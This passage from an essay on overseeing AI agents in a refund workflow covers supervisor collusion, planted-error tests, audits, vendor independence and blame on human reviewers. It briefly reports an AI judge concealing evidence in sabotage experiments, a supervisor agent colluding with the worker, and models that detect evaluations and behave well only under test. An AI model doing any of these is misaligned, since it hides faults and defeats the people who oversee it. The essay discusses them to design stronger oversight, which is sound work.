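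Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, adds the danger that the supervisor and worker collude. In his model, an owner employs a supervisor to find out something the worker wants to hide, such as how easy the job is. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence, which he can conceal but can't forge. If the evidence would cost the worker $100, the worker will pay up to $100 to suppress it, so the owner has to offer the supervisor at least as much to produce it. This prevents collusion, but the added expense makes a corruptible supervisor worth less to the owner than an honest one.

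AI agents can end up in a similar position without bribes. A supervisor may suppress evidence because it shares the worker's aim, as the AI judge did in the sabotage experiments that DeBardeleben describes, or because the worker has persuaded it to. Developers can also cause this by rewarding both agents for closed requests.

If the supervisor has to cite the order and delivery records for each hold, it will find it hard to forge a reason, because the finance manager can check them. But the supervisor can still conceal evidence, so someone also has to review the refunds it approved, which don't normally reach the finance manager.

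#### Planted errors and audits

The shop can plant known errors for the supervisor, as it does for the finance manager. If it plants five improper refund requests a day, the supervisor will have seen 100 after 20 working days. If it has approved 20 of them, its true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29% (a 95% range). The test refunds should resemble the worker's real mistakes, because the supervisor and the worker can make correlated errors. They should also look like ordinary requests, because a supervisor that is careful only during tests would catch every test refund. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour.

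Auditing real approvals is a less effective way to measure how often the supervisor misses improper refunds. Only about four of the 964 requests it approves each day are improper. If somebody spends an hour checking 20 approvals at random, the chance of finding even one improper refund is about 8% a day. Over 20 working days the chance is about 81%, with one or two found on average, which is far too few to estimate a miss rate. But an audit can find kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant, such as refunds already paid through the old payment system. The shop therefore needs both audits and planted mistakes. It can get more from the audit by sampling heavily just below the 4% threshold, as long as it also checks some refunds that the supervisor approved with high confidence.

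These methods test the supervisor's judgement, but the shop also has to test whether the limits on the supervisor's authority hold. The IMDA framework recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check this. For example, the shop could submit a $250 test refund with the supervisor's approval attached and check that the payment system refuses it.

#### Independence

A supervisor's vendor can't be the only judge of how well it works. DeBardeleben's rule is that whatever proposes an action shouldn't also be its sole approver and auditor. If one company sells the shop both the worker and the supervisor, it has a reason to make both look good, and every miss it reports by the supervisor also reveals a fault in the worker. Gartner, which sells advice about the market, expects companies to want independent guardian layers, but that forecast isn't evidence that independent supervisors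 catch more.

Independence also has problems. A vendor that sells only supervisors looks more useful the more its product flags, so the product may produce too many false blocks. Two vendors may also build on the same model, in which case their products share the same blind spots. The shop should ask which model each product runs on, and keep control of the planted errors and the audit.

When the chain of agents crosses company boundaries, the shop can't inspect the far end. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one directly below it and send a signed report up the chain. The shop would then check how well the delivery company's agent monitors the warehouse's agent, without watching the warehouse. To trust those reports, it would need a third party to certify the delivery company's monitoring. This leaves the problem of who oversees the certifier, which is tolerable if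 the certifier is a company that can lose its business or be sued for certifying badly.

### When blame falls on the wrong person

Ending the chain with a person also risks giving a company somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people tend to hold the nearest human responsible when an automated system fails, even if that human had little control over it. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

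One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control room light made it look closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but they were working with misleading information. A finance manager who sees "return confirmed" while the box sits unopened in the warehouse is in much the same position.

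Escalation owners are unusually exposed to this. Suppose the shop grows to 10,000 requests a day and hires nobody, which leaves the finance manager about a minute for each of her 454 cases, and she approves an improper refund. The log shows that a competent person with full authority approved the payment. That is accurate but badly misleading, because whoever chose not to give her more help was the one who decided that she would miss cases like this.

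An escalation owner can still be to blame. If she had 20 cases that day and released the refund without reading the carrier's record on her screen, the mistake is hers. To decide whether she is at fault, the shop can ask what she could see, how long she had, and whether she could have refused without being overruled. It should record the answers at the time, since people will remember the workload differently after a large loss.

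Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb liability. They suggest adding "cognitive friction", such as requiring the reviewer to justify her decision in writing when a case is uncertain, while letting routine cases through smoothly. This could make her pay more attention to the cases that need it. But if the shop requires written reasons without reducing her queue, she will write them in a hurry, and the records will be more detailed even though she still lacks the time to decide properly.

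The duty in Article 26 gives some protection against this, if regulators read it strictly. It requires the deployer to assign a competent person and give them authority and support, so a company that assigned 454 cases a day to one employee would have trouble showing that it had complied. A business can follow the same principle even if no law requires it. The finance manager should be able to raise the escalation threshold, ask for a deputy or pause the AI worker when she can't keep up with the queue. If the shop's owner refuses, the log should record the refusal under the owner's name.
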